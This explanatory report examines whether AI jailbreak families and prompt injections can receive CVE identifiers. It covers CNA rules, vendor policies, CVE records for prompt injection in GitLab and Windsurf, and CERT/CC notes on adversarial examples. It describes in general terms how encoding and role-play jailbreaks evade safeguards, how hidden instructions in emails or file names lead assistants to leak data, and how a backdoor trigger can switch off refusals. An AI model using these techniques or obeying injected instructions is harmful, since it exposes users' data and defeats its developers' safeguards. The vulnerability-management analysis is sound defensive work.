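# Identifiers and catalogue records for families of AI jailbreak techniques

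## What is a jailbreak family, and what do vulnerability identifiers do?

A jailbreak is a way of getting a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to produce what its safeguards should withhold. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on making a weapon, and often add filters that screen inputs and outputs. A jailbreak gets past the training, the filters or both. A jailbreak family is a set of jailbreaks that rely on the same idea, regardless of their wording or target model.

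Security flaws in ordinary software, such as a web server or a phone's operating system, usually receive a CVE ID, a unique public number from the decades-old Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program. Manufacturers, the press and customers' IT departments can use this number to refer to the same flaw. Most jailbreak families have no such number. Researchers know them by coined names such as DeepInception and TokenBreak, or by loose descriptions such as "role-play". Whether a number would help depends on what exactly it would identify.

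### Prompt, technique, family, weakness

Suppose a chatbot refuses a request, then complies when the user rewrites the request in a simple code. People might call any of four things here "the jailbreak".

The prompt is the exact text that the user sent. Changing even one word makes it a different prompt, so a filter that looks only for the original string will miss the new version. The technique is the method behind the text, here encoding a request so that it no longer looks like one. The family includes every technique that disguises a request from the safeguards while leaving it readable to the model, such as using codes or drawing letters with keyboard symbols. The weakness is a property of the model, and it exists whether or not anyone writes a prompt to exploit it. Perhaps the model's safety training covered plain English far better than encoded text.

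Researchers already group jailbreaks this way. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy based partly on attacks from a red-teaming challenge (an organised attempt to break a system), sorts techniques into seven families by the main mechanism each uses to get past the safeguards. One family covers encoding and obfuscation, another covers persuasion, and a third covers impersonation and fictional scenarios.

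A family can also be studied without choosing a particular target model. *BELLS-O* (2026) evaluates supervisors, which are separate systems that monitor a language model and block dangerous exchanges. It tests whether a supervisor detects "model-agnostic jailbreaks", not whether a given jailbreak works on a given model. The evaluation therefore includes only the typical patterns of each attack family and does not tune them for each target. A supervisor should block a known pattern even when the model would have refused anyway. The family is therefore the useful unit for this sort of defence, and its success against a particular version of a model has to be measured separately.

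Technique and weakness are harder to separate. The survey *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", 2026) has one category for attacks that steer a model gradually over several turns of conversation and another for attacks in which a second language model writes and refines the prompts. Both describe what the attacker does, but its "flaw-based" category is defined by weaknesses of particular models, such as poor handling of some languages or gaps in the training data. A second model could easily write prompts that exploit poor handling of a language, and that attack would belong in two categories. *SoK* classifies such attacks by their dominant mechanism. This works well enough for a survey, but two cataloguers working separately might disagree about which mechanism dominates.

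### Prompt injection and ordinary bugs

Prompt injection is text that reaches a model as input and makes an application act against its operator's or user's instructions. In the standard example, a stranger emails someone whose AI assistant reads their mail, and the assistant follows instructions hidden in the message and sends private correspondence to the stranger. The user is the victim in this case, whereas in a jailbreak the user is usually the attacker and gets the model to break its developer's rules about what it may produce.

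The attacker's goals are a good way to distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections, because the texts can look alike. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes these goals among the dimensions of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The two can also occur together, as when a hidden instruction uses a jailbreak technique to overcome the model's refusal. Researchers do not always separate them. For example, *BELLS-O* took some of its jailbreak patterns from BIPIA, a benchmark for prompt injection.

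AI products also contain ordinary software bugs. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives the example of model file formats that let hidden code run when a program loads the file. An attacker can use this to take over a machine without the model producing any output. Converting the file to a safe format removes the risk, and NVIDIA accepts that such a flaw can merit a CVE ID. It treats jailbreaks differently, arguing that the model "applies its parameters as trained" and that the failure lies with an application that does not detect or limit hostile queries.

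NVIDIA argues that models should almost never receive CVE IDs, though this is the company's position and not a CVE Program rule. Its distinction between software bugs and model behavior is sound. A programmer can find and rewrite the code that causes a loading bug, but nobody can point to the part of a model's weights that lets a role-play prompt succeed.

### What a CVE ID is for

A CVE ID is meant to let several parties discuss a vulnerability and be confident that they mean the same one, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026, in effect since 25 August). The program's *Terminology* marks "CVE" on its own as "Ambiguous" because people use it for the ID, its record, the whole list and the program.

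CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the numbers, each within a stated scope. Many are software companies that cover their own products. Others are open-source foundations, national incident-response teams, security researchers or firms that run bug bounties. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University for flaws that affect several vendors, is one of the more general CNAs and describes its role in *What is CVE?*. It generally numbers only the flaws it coordinates itself.

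The CNA with the most fitting scope, often the product's maker, has the right of first refusal to assign the number. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body known as a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it directs another CNA to assign the number, which must happen within 72 hours of the Root learning of the refusal.

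CNAs should assign a number whether or not a fix exists, because attackers can exploit a flaw before it is fixed. According to a timeline from HHS, the US health department, Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used Java logging library, was first reported on 24 November. The first known exploitation was on 1 December, four days before a new version was released on 5 December.

Much of the rulebook is about avoiding duplicates. Products that are vulnerable because they contain the same faulty code must share one CVE ID. If they do not share the code, or the CNA cannot tell, each should have its own. If duplicates still occur, a CNA can merge the records and reject the extra ID, with an explanation.

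The record behind the number is short, and deliberately so: MITRE's *CVE Overview for Prospective CNAs* (2017) lists the minimal information in an entry as a design choice. (MITRE is the non-profit organisation that acts as the program's secretariat.) Under the current rules a record must contain

- at least one product whose status is "affected" or "unknown", with details such as the supplier's name and the versions;
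- the type or cause of the flaw, preferably as an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of types of weakness, though a CNA that does not yet know the type may add it later;
- a description in English prose;
- at least one public reference other than the record itself.

It should also identify the versions that contain a fix. A tag marks flaws in products offered only as hosted services, which run on the supplier's machines. Most people use chatbots this way.

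### One number from report to patch

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that many websites and devices used to encrypt their traffic. One feature of the library let two machines check that their connection was still alive by echoing a short message. The code mishandled the message's length, so an attacker could also get back up to 64 kilobytes of the server's memory at a time, which might include passwords and secret keys.

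*CVE-2014-0160 (GCVE-0-2014-0160)* (2014), a copy of the record hosted by Luxembourg's incident-response centre, CIRCL, gives the publication date as 7 April 2014 and lists Red Hat as the CNA that assigned the number. On 8 April, CERT/CC published its own note, *OpenSSL TLS heartbeat extension read overflow discloses sensitive information* (2014), under the number VU#720951. It advised installing OpenSSL 1.0.1g and then replacing any keys and passwords that might have leaked.

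The note also covers more than forty vendors and software projects, and their replies show why a common number was useful. Most supplied firewalls, databases or operating systems that contained OpenSSL, each with its own version numbers. FreeBSD replied that it had patched version 10.0, and cited both CVE-2014-0160 and the CERT/CC number. Wind River's answer varied by product. VxWorks was safe, one release of its Linux was vulnerable, and another was vulnerable only if the customer had installed an optional package. Without the shared number, a customer with equipment from six of these companies would have had to work out from six differently worded notices that they all concerned the same flaw.

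Security tools use the number as well. ZAP's *Alert Tag* page, part of the documentation for a scanner that probes websites, lists two Heartbleed alerts under CVE-2014-0160. An administrator who sees such an alert can look up the number to find the patch. NVD's *CVE-2014-0160 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, collects dozens of links under the same number to advisories, patches, mailing-list posts and some exploit code. Many of the links no longer work, including the one to OpenSSL's own advisory, but the number still identifies the vulnerability.

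It did not solve every problem of identification. The makers of the web server nginx had released version 1.4.7 in March 2014. On 8 April they silently repackaged it with the repaired library, so the same version number covered both a vulnerable build and a fixed one. Matching a flaw in a component to the products that contain it remains difficult. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat blamed inconsistent naming and incomplete identifiers.

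### Names, types and scores

A CVE ID does not indicate how serious a flaw is, a point speakers at the July forum stressed. Jerry Gamblin of the security firm Empirical Security described CVE as a naming program and argued that growth in the list is no sign of catastrophe. Ray Carney of Tenable, another security firm, said that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether an organisation should deal with it first. These were personal views, but they are consistent with the program's rules, which do not require a record to include a severity score.

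After a record appears, NVD adds data to it, including a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). INCIBE's *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists two scores for Heartbleed under the same identifier, 5.0 ("medium") in version 2 of CVSS and 7.5 ("high") in version 3. The scores differ only because the formula changed. As NVD explains in a comment on the entry, version 2 measured the impact on the machine that had the flaw, so it left out the harm a thief might do elsewhere with a stolen key.

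Two other schemes apply specifically to AI. MITRE ATLAS is a knowledge base of tactics, techniques and case studies of attacks on AI systems. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, is an open database that separates recurring failure modes from reports of single occurrences. The table lists them alongside Heartbleed's labels.

| Label | What one entry stands for | Who issues it | For Heartbleed |
|---|---|---|---|
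| CVE ID | A single vulnerability in a product | CNAs | CVE-2014-0160 |
| CWE entry | A type of weakness that recurs across products | MITRE | CWE-125, out-of-bounds read |
| ATLAS technique | A method of attacking AI systems | MITRE | None; AI only |
| VU# note | A coordinated advisory, often for several vendors | CERT/CC | VU#720951 |
| AVID report | Evidence of one occurrence of an AI failure | AVID | None; AI only |
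| CVSS score (not an identifier) | The severity of a vulnerability | NVD, among others | 5.0 or 7.5, depending on the version |

It isn't obvious which of these labels, if any, fits a jailbreak family, because a family has something in common with nearly every row. It is a method of attack, which suggests ATLAS, but it exploits a weakness that recurs from model to model, which suggests CWE. It can affect several companies at once, as the flaws in CERT/CC's notes often do, and the evidence for it arrives as reports of single occurrences. But a defender who hears of a new family most wants to know which products and versions it affects and whether a fix exists, which is the information in a CVE record.

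## Does the CVE program accept jailbreaks as vulnerabilities?

No CVE program rule mentions jailbreaks. The rules mention artificial intelligence only once, in a provision that forbids a CNA to decide whether to assign a CVE ID solely because of the type of technology involved. CVE Board members described assignment as technology neutral in *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, an episode of the We Speak CVE podcast. A jailbreak therefore has to meet the same definition of a vulnerability as a flaw in a web server. Most jailbreaks probably don't meet it, although parts of the wording are open to argument. OpenAI, which would decide first whether a ChatGPT jailbreak gets a CVE ID, has already ruled jailbreaks out.

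### Testing a jailbreak against the definition

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability in two parts. One describes "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product" that an attacker can exploit, with a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. The other describes conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A semicolon separates the two parts, and the wording does not make clear whether a flaw must satisfy both or only one.

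In the simplest case, a customer gets a chatbot to write instructions it should have refused. Nobody's data leaks, no other account is affected and the service keeps running.

A chatbot is a product even if it exists only as a hosted service. Every CVE record must list a product, so a jailbreak of a named model could have a record, but a jailbreak family described without reference to any model could not. The rules also advise against assigning CVE IDs to flaws in products that were never publicly available, so a jailbreak that works only on a developer's internal test model would not qualify.

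Whether the chatbot has a weakness is more debatable. NVIDIA objects that a jailbroken model is only applying its parameters as trained, which assumes that a vulnerability requires a defect in code. The definition has no such requirement. The rules even allow a CNA to find a new vulnerability in an unchanged product because circumstances have changed. Their examples are cryptographic algorithms that became insecure as computers grew more powerful, and protocols that send data unencrypted, which was once tolerated. Neither example requires a programming mistake. A model that refuses a request in plain English but grants it when it is encoded in a simple way arguably has a weakness in the same broad sense.

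The case for a CVE ID is easier to make when someone has deliberately sabotaged a model, for example by tampering with its training so that a secret phrase switches off its refusals. Ordinary jailbreaks don't require such tampering. The CVE rules let a CNA treat a product that someone has modified to become malicious as a vulnerability. NVIDIA opposes CVE IDs for models but accepts that deliberately backdoored ones may warrant them.

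The biggest obstacle is showing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. A breach of confidentiality normally means that someone reads data they have no right to read. A jailbroken chatbot produces text that its developer wanted to withhold, but the text is newly generated and is nobody's private record. It would be different if the model recited another customer's messages. Integrity is harmed only in a loose sense, because the answer departs from what the developer intended but no stored data or program changes, and the next customer gets the same model as before. The jailbreak does not affect availability.

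The remaining part of the definition concerns security policy. A jailbreak plainly violates a developer's policies on what its model may produce, but these look more like terms of service than security policies. The rules limit the program to "technical, cybersecurity Vulnerabilities", and their examples of a security impact include an increase in an attacker's access and a decrease in a target's availability. A customer who jailbreaks a chatbot already has permission to use it, and gets an answer that the developer did not want it to give.

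The distinction is weaker where a developer restricts a capability to certain users. In April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model tuned for security work, only for members of its trusted-access program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). If a jailbreak got an ordinary customer the same help from the standard model, a researcher could reasonably call that an increase in access. That argument would be much harder to make for a jailbreak that only gets a chatbot to swear.

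### Bypassing an imperfect defence

A CNA that accepted this argument would still have to deal with the current rule on bypasses, under which a CNA should not treat the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. No virus scanner recognises every virus, for example, so a new virus that evades one does not reveal a flaw in the scanner. The filters that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs are imperfect detectors of much the same kind. Refusal training fits the wording less neatly, because it changes how the model responds rather than adding a separate detection step, but a CNA could easily apply the rule to it by analogy.

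The rule has exceptions, and the program has recently changed them. Version 4.0 of the rules, from 2024, gave the example of a product that "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so". If a developer advertised a filter against encoded requests, researchers could have argued that this exception applied by showing that an encoded request got through. Version 4.2.0, in force since August 2026, replaces this example with two others, a technique that is fundamentally ineffective and a specific vulnerability in how someone has implemented it. The revision history describes the change as a clarification.

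Some filter failures would clearly qualify under the new wording. For example, if a malformed message crashed the filter and every later request went straight to the model, that would be a specific vulnerability in an implementation. It is less clear whether a filter's inability to read a code that the model reads easily would qualify. A researcher might argue that a defence is fundamentally ineffective if it fails against a whole family of jailbreaks most of the time. But the rules don't specify the attack success rate at which a defence counts as ineffective, so two CNAs could disagree about the same test results.

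The rules would allow both views. In them, "should not" means "not recommended", which is weaker than "must not", and the exceptions are only examples. The rules also leave each CNA to judge whether a security policy or claim has been violated. If a CNA makes a reasonable effort and still cannot decide, it should err on the side of assigning a number, so that people can identify and discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. If a consensus then develops about such issues, the program must consider updating its rules.

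This is the most helpful provision for anyone who wants a number for a jailbreak, but it applies only when a CNA is undecided. Anyone who disagrees with the resulting assignment may dispute it, and the record may then carry a "disputed" tag and an explanation.

### The AI Working Group's playbook

The program has known for some time that CNAs need more guidance than this. It formed an AI Working Group in August 2024, according to *No CVE, No Problem*, an article by the security vendor Zafran. By December the group had written a survey to determine what is "CVE-able" in AI technology, according to the CVE Program's (2024) working group notes for that month. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 8 January describe a document the group was drafting for the Board, which would guide what the program told CNAs about AI once the Board agreed on it. Board members also wanted a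 blog post explaining the reasoning, so that the formal guidance would not come as a surprise. Two weeks later the group was still clarifying its terminology and working out "guardrails" for assignment, according to notes from the CVE Program (2025).

The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October describe a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The playbook covered issues such as prompt injection and bugs in the loading of model files, and aimed to clarify when a flaw in an AI system should receive a CVE ID. The group emphasised that most issues arise in the applications that use AI models, not in the models themselves, and asked the Board for comments, particularly on the criteria for assignment. The discussion also covered the need for precise guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit, a distinction that is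 hard to apply to jailbreaks.

The Board had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. Members broadly supported a related proposal to put case studies on the CVE website, with CNAs supplying practical examples of assignments. The minutes contain no mention of jailbreaks, and the program does not appear to have published the playbook in either form.

The best clue to the group's thinking is Zafran's second-hand account of its early conclusions, which include a distinction between two kinds of prompt injection. Cases that are essentially detection bypasses generally do not qualify for a CVE ID, but cases that produce a classic security weakness, such as hidden functionality or the exposure of personal data, can. By this reasoning, a pure jailbreak would not get a CVE ID, because it bypasses a safeguard without exposing anyone's data. The distinction is consistent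 with the rule on imperfect defences and with the playbook's emphasis on applications. However, this is one vendor's account, and the group may have revised its conclusions since.

### Flaws that AI finds

Much of the program's recent activity on AI concerns tools that find flaws in ordinary software, rather than jailbreaks. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that sponsors the program, said that AI companies "should be better represented" in it. Infosecurity Magazine reported her remarks a few days after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company says found thousands of previously unknown flaws during testing. The program was already growing quickly. Jerry Gamblin forecast about 70,000 new CVE records for 2026, compared with 48,171 in 2025.

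The CVE Program's July 2026 forum was about the same development. More than 700 people registered, and the speakers discussed duplicate reports, false positives and the strain on volunteers who maintain open-source software. The forum's notes include "prompt attacks" in a list of new AI-specific risks, which the program compiled from participants' survey answers. They contain no discussion of whether a jailbreak should have a CVE ID.

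Under the CVE Program's new *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, leading AI companies could become CNAs for vulnerabilities that they discover with their models. The pilot will run for six months, and the program will then review it. A participating company must provide reproducible evidence, have people validate its findings and notify the software's maker before going public. If the maker is not a CNA, the company can assign a CVE number after 72 hours, provided that no other CNA has done so.

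Two of the pilot's conditions would exclude most jailbreaks, even if a participant wanted to assign them CVE IDs. The participant must identify the product by pointing to a repository or a download, and a hosted chatbot has neither. It also may not assign IDs to flaws in the products of a supplier that is itself a listed CNA, such as OpenAI, so a rival that discovered a jailbreak of ChatGPT could not use the pilot to give it a CVE ID. A model with downloadable weights from a developer outside the program might meet both conditions, but the jailbreak would still have to count as a vulnerability under the ordinary rules, which continue to apply in the pilot.

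### What AI companies will number

Because of the right of first refusal, a company's own policy can matter more than the Board's discussions. OpenAI (2025) published its policy on 20 November, covering technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, its data or the software it distributes. The policy excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities" and gives jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses as examples. OpenAI encourages people to report these through dedicated channels instead.

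OpenAI's policy uses the word "vulnerabilities" for the jailbreaks it excludes. Under the CVE program's rules, other CNAs should agree when a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability. But OpenAI's wording probably doesn't count as such a determination, because the purpose of the sentence is to exclude jailbreaks.

A separate provision would exclude most jailbreaks of ChatGPT anyway. OpenAI generally assigns CVE IDs to flaws in software that it distributes, including those that users must act to resolve. It generally does not reserve them for "server-side issues", and ChatGPT's models run on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI also limits CVE IDs to exploitable flaws that it considers important, and gives none to misconfigurations or purely informational findings.

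Excluding server-side flaws makes some practical sense, because customers have nothing to install when a company repairs its own servers, and a CVE ID may only give them another notice to read. But the exclusion is hard to reconcile with the program's rules, which say a CNA must not reject a flaw solely because it affects a cloud service. OpenAI qualifies its exclusion with "generally," which leaves it some room to comply.

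The practical argument is also weaker for jailbreaks than for other flaws in hosted services. For example, a shop that has built a customer-service assistant on OpenAI's model and learns of a jailbreak can add its own filter or restrict what the assistant does while it waits for OpenAI to respond. The CVE Program recommends that a CNA disclose and number a vulnerability if anyone other than the supplier needs to act or assess the risk. If jailbreaks counted as vulnerabilities, many would meet that condition.

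*Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026. Its scope covers vulnerabilities in software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. This looks broader than OpenAI's policy because it includes services, and Claude is mostly a hosted service. Anthropic might still not assign CVE IDs to jailbreaks of Claude. A CNA's scope establishes which products it may assign IDs for, but the CNA must still decide whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability.

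*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) surveyed policies across the industry on which security problems outsiders may report. This is a looser test than eligibility for a CVE ID, because a company can accept a report and fix the problem without the problem getting a CVE ID. Starting from a list of 264 vendors, the researchers found that 36% had no channel for reports and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI security.

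Vendors' policies treated flaws described in traditional security terms as within scope 90% of the time. The figure was also 90% for model extraction, where an attacker copies a model by querying it. It was 80% for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misjudge them, and 71% for prompt injection. Jailbreaking was among the categories vendors seldom accepted. OpenAI's exclusion of jailbreaks therefore seems typical, though some vendors may, like OpenAI, take jailbreak reports through a separate safety channel.

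A company's refusal need not be final, because the question can go to the Root that supervises it. The rules treat a CNA that "preemptively documents that it will not assign" the same as one that turns down a particular request. A researcher who published a jailbreak of ChatGPT could therefore cite OpenAI's policy and ask the Root for a decision straight away. Either ruling would give other CNAs firmer guidance than a draft playbook.

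The route is different for a jailbreak that is not yet public. If the CNA has determined that no vulnerability exists, the researcher has to use the program's dispute process. If the CNA accepts that one exists but chooses not to assign a number, the researcher can ask a CNA of last resort, which handles flaws that no one else will number. The August 2026 revision introduced this distinction. It also required CNAs to offer a way to request a number without accepting terms that would prevent its assignment or publication. A CNA that does not offer one loses its right of first refusal.

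### Prompt injections with CVE IDs

Prompt injection in an application can already get a CVE ID, and some of the records show what qualifies it. They fall under CWE-1427, a category for products that build prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing the data from the developer's instructions. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* reproduces the full CVE records in this category, including these five.

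| CVE ID | Affected product | What the flaw allows | Assigned by | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-3303 | GitLab, several version ranges from 16.0 | Theft of a private issue's contents | GitLab | 6.4 |
| CVE-2025-36730 | Windsurf 1.10.7 | Instructions hidden in a file name | Tenable | 4.6 |
| CVE-2025-10875 | Salesforce Mulesoft Anypoint Code Builder before 1.11.6 | Code injection | Salesforce | 6.5 |
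| CVE-2025-64318 | Salesforce Mulesoft Anypoint Code Builder before 1.12.1 | Changes to configuration files | Salesforce | 5.3 |
| CVE-2025-64320 | Salesforce Agentforce Vibes Extension before 3.2.0 | Code injection | Salesforce | 6.5 |

Programmers use GitLab to store code and track bugs and tasks as "issues", which they can make private. An outside researcher found that an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, and reported this through GitLab's bug bounty program. GitLab reserved a CVE ID for the vulnerability in April 2024 and published the record in February 2025.

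This flaw meets every criterion that was hard to apply to the pure jailbreak. The affected product is GitLab, with exact version ranges, and the weakness has a CWE entry. The harm is a loss of confidentiality, because someone's private text reaches a person who should not see it. Marking an issue private is an ordinary security policy, since it controls who can read the issue. Customers can also act on the record by upgrading to version 17.6.5, 17.7.4, 17.8.2 or later.

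According to the severity score, the attacker needs an account with low privileges and some action by another user. The score rates the impact on confidentiality and integrity as high and the impact on availability as nil. The record does not name the language model that processed the injected text. (Nor can the public easily find out more about the attack, because both of the record's references require permission to view.)

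Windsurf is a code editor with an AI assistant. An attacker could put instructions in a file name, the editor would append the name to the user's prompt, and the assistant would follow the instructions. This time the description names a model, SWE-1, and places the flaw in the editor's "Write mode", but the record lists only Windsurf as an affected product. Tenable, the security firm that assigned the CVE number, evidently named the model to describe the conditions of the attack and attributed the flaw to the editor. That is sensible, since the editor passed an untrusted file name to the model as part of the user's request. But the record lists no status for other models, so a reader cannot tell whether switching models would have helped.

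Even when a prompt injection relies on a jailbreak technique, the CVE ID identifies the flaw in the application. If the same technique helped attackers exploit three applications, there could be three CVE records, and none of the required fields would connect them.

### Looking for a jailbreak in the CVE list

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, tried to measure how much of the CVE list concerns AI. The study, presented at the AI and security workshop AISec, covers about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. That was too many to read by hand, so he built a system of AI agents to sort them, in which one component proposes an answer and another criticises it (an "actor-critic" pattern). The system classifies each record as unrelated to AI, "AI Supply Chain" or "Adversarial AI", then matches the adversarial records to the types of attack in NIST's taxonomy.

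About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Two-thirds of these, or 1.05% of the total, were traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, the software that people use to build and run AI systems. Only 0.52% of the total, or fewer than 700 records, involved adversarial AI. These disclosures increased from 2024 onwards. Maugeri found some of NIST's categories underrepresented and called for more research on them and more detailed reports.

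These figures are a better guide to proportions than to exact counts. Because the category is so rare, even an accurate classifier can distort its size. If the system mistook one in 200 of the unrelated records for adversarial AI, it would add about 630 false entries and nearly double the category. Short CVE descriptions also make the records harder to classify, and Maugeri recommends that future work use full advisories and other outside sources.

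The adversarial category includes prompt injection as well as jailbreaks, so the 0.52% is not a count of jailbreaks with CVE numbers. None of the five records in the table lists a model as the affected product, and no known CVE record covers a pure jailbreak, in which nothing else goes wrong. One could still exist among the hundreds of thousands of entries in the CVE list, perhaps with a description that doesn't use the word "jailbreak". Even then, it would not show that the program accepts jailbreaks, because each CNA makes its own decisions and may later reject a record it has published if it concludes that there was no vulnerability.

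## What happened when CERT/CC numbered whole classes of AI weakness?

CERT/CC's numbered vulnerability notes usually describe flaws in products, often ones that also have a CVE ID. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) points out that some notes cover problems that are out of scope for CVE entirely. In 2020 CERT/CC gave one number to a weakness in a whole method of training AI systems. In 2025 it gave one number to two jailbreak families that it listed as affecting chatbots from eight companies. Neither note has a CVE ID.

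### One number for a training method

On 19 March 2020 CERT/CC published VU#425163, a note about classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. For example, a face-recognition system matches photographs to names. Developers commonly train classifiers by gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's internal values little by little to reduce its errors. According to the note, anyone who can influence the inputs to a classifier trained this way can force it to give wrong answers.

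The formal definition starts with training, which aims to find the internal values that minimize the expected error. For a neural network, the best values are often too hard to compute, so developers accept values that are good enough. Suppose the resulting network gives an input *x* the label *y*. The network is vulnerable if an attacker can find a second input, *x′*, that differs from *x* by less than some amount ε but receives a completely different label of the attacker's choosing. For a photograph, ε might be a change in the pixels too slight for a person to notice.

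This works as a description of a class of systems but is a poor test for any one of them, because CERT/CC did not fix the size of ε, how to measure the difference between two inputs, or the share of inputs for which an attack must succeed. Two testers who made different choices could disagree about the same face-recognition system. The effort required also varied, from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time in the cases CERT/CC knew of.

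The examples in the note have little in common beyond the training method. An attacker could make a speech-recognition system transcribe a recording as any text they liked, or use specially made glasses frames to pass as someone else in photographs. In 2019, researchers put stickers on the road surface of a closed course to make a Tesla on autopilot change lanes.

CERT/CC knew of no specific practical fix. It recommended adversarial training, in which developers add manipulated examples to the training data, but warned that this makes attacks harder and does not rule them out. It also advised surrounding the classifier with ordinary security measures. It rejected some proposed defences, such as altering the data before the classifier receives it, because they fail against an attacker who knows about them.

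The note names no affected vendor, and CERT/CC notified none, because the advisory was generic. Its CVSS score is 0 because the ratings used to calculate it are all blank, not because anyone found the flaw harmless.

VU#425163 also covers a chatbot's input filter if the filter is a neural network trained by gradient descent. The operator would learn from the note that someone could probably fool the filter, but not how easily, or whether a competitor's filter was any better.

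### What a CVE ID would have changed

Three of the note's four authors and April Galyardt then worked through what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE IDs. Spring and colleagues presented this thought experiment at the New Security Paradigms Workshop in October 2020. They chose CVE IDs because so much security work depends on them. For example, when US government rules require federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in NVD, where every entry needs a CVE ID.

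"On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems" examines six areas of vulnerability management: discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response. It first considers assigning an identifying number to an algorithm, using VU#425163 as the example.

Discovery would change least, because academics were already finding these flaws and had published more than 1,900 papers on the subject since 2014. The difficulty would be deciding how many numbers to assign. Two web browsers with the same type of bug get separate CVE IDs, so two algorithms with the same type of flaw should as well. But products built on the same algorithm would share its number, because they inherit its flaws and nobody can fix them independently of it.

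Analysts who receive vulnerability reports often use CVSS scores to help decide which flaws to handle first. Spring and colleagues tried to score VU#425163. An attacker might be able to act over a network, automate the attack and succeed without an account or any help from a user. CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case, which includes a crash for an algorithm that might steer a car. Even with no loss of confidentiality, the score was 10.0, the maximum. The researchers doubted that this was sensible and suspected that CVSS was at fault. An algorithm has so many uses that it is hard to say which worst case is reasonable. Jailbreaks would present the same difficulty, since one might produce an offensive joke from one application and a working phishing campaign from another.

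Missing information would hinder both analysis and coordination. A security team needs to know whether it has the vulnerable component, but proprietary products rarely reveal which algorithms they use, and vendors might call that a trade secret. A coordinator would therefore not know which vendors to notify. The researchers who found the weakness would probably be puzzled, since it had been public for years.

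Security researchers normally warn a vendor and allow time for a fix before they publish, but machine-learning researchers tended to publish without warning. The authors thought a conflict between these disclosure habits was "almost certain", though they did not try to predict its outcome.

Assigning CVE IDs might help least with response. Simple vulnerability scans probably could not detect an algorithm flaw, so staff would have to track affected systems by hand, or no one would connect the CVE IDs to deployed systems. Even with tracking, staff might know exactly which systems were vulnerable and still have no fix to apply. More hopefully, owners might realise how many vulnerable systems they had and reconsider whether they needed them or how well they had protected them.

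### Numbering the model instead

The paper then repeated the exercise for a model object, the trained model itself. A model object is closer to an ordinary product because it has a version and may stay in use for years. The example was a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hid its wearer from Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, two systems that detect people in images. The paper called the imaginary record "CVE-tee".

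A record this specific could contain more useful advice than VU#425163, where the advice could only be general. For example, a site that relied on one of these detectors could require uniforms or switch to infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a printed shirt.

Assigning CVE IDs to trained models would create many more records, each open for an unknown length of time. Spring and colleagues wrote that every trained model at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew how its owner had defended it, so every released model would have at least one unresolved CVE ID. They still expected no more than several hundred such assignments a year, compared with about 20,000 CVE IDs in 2019. Deciding which copies of a model should share a record would also be hard. Developers had rebuilt Faster R-CNN, for example, in several programming frameworks, and tracking all the versions and their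 derivatives would be a substantial task. Some researchers might stop releasing models if they saw a CVE ID as a mark against their work.

CVE-2019-8760 may already have been something like a model-level CVE ID. It covers a flaw in Face ID, Apple's face-recognition software, which Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple released no details of the fix, so exactly what changed is unclear.

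The same choice exists for jailbreaks. One record for a family would cover every vulnerable chatbot but could offer only broad advice. Records for individual models could include specific fixes, but there would be far more of them, and someone would have to recognise that they were about the same family.

### The rules favoured a number, but the analysts were divided

Spring and colleagues also checked whether CERT/CC, as a CNA, could have assigned a CVE ID to VU#425163. They used version 3.0 of the CNA rules, which did not "adhere to a strict definition of a vulnerability" and left much to each CNA's discretion.

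The first problem was ownership: if a product's owner considers something a vulnerability, other parties must accept that, but nobody owns gradient descent. MD5, a cryptographic algorithm with known weaknesses, has a CVE ID, and a standards body maintains its specification. The closest thing to an owner of gradient descent would be the researchers who wrote the original papers, and they are hardly responsible for maintaining it.

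The rules also let a CNA rely on a violated security policy. The paper suggested that a classifier's acceptable error rate could serve as such a policy, since an attacker who feeds the classifier unusual inputs pushes its error rate above that level. As an alternative, it suggested pointing to a negative impact, which seemed likely in at least some systems.

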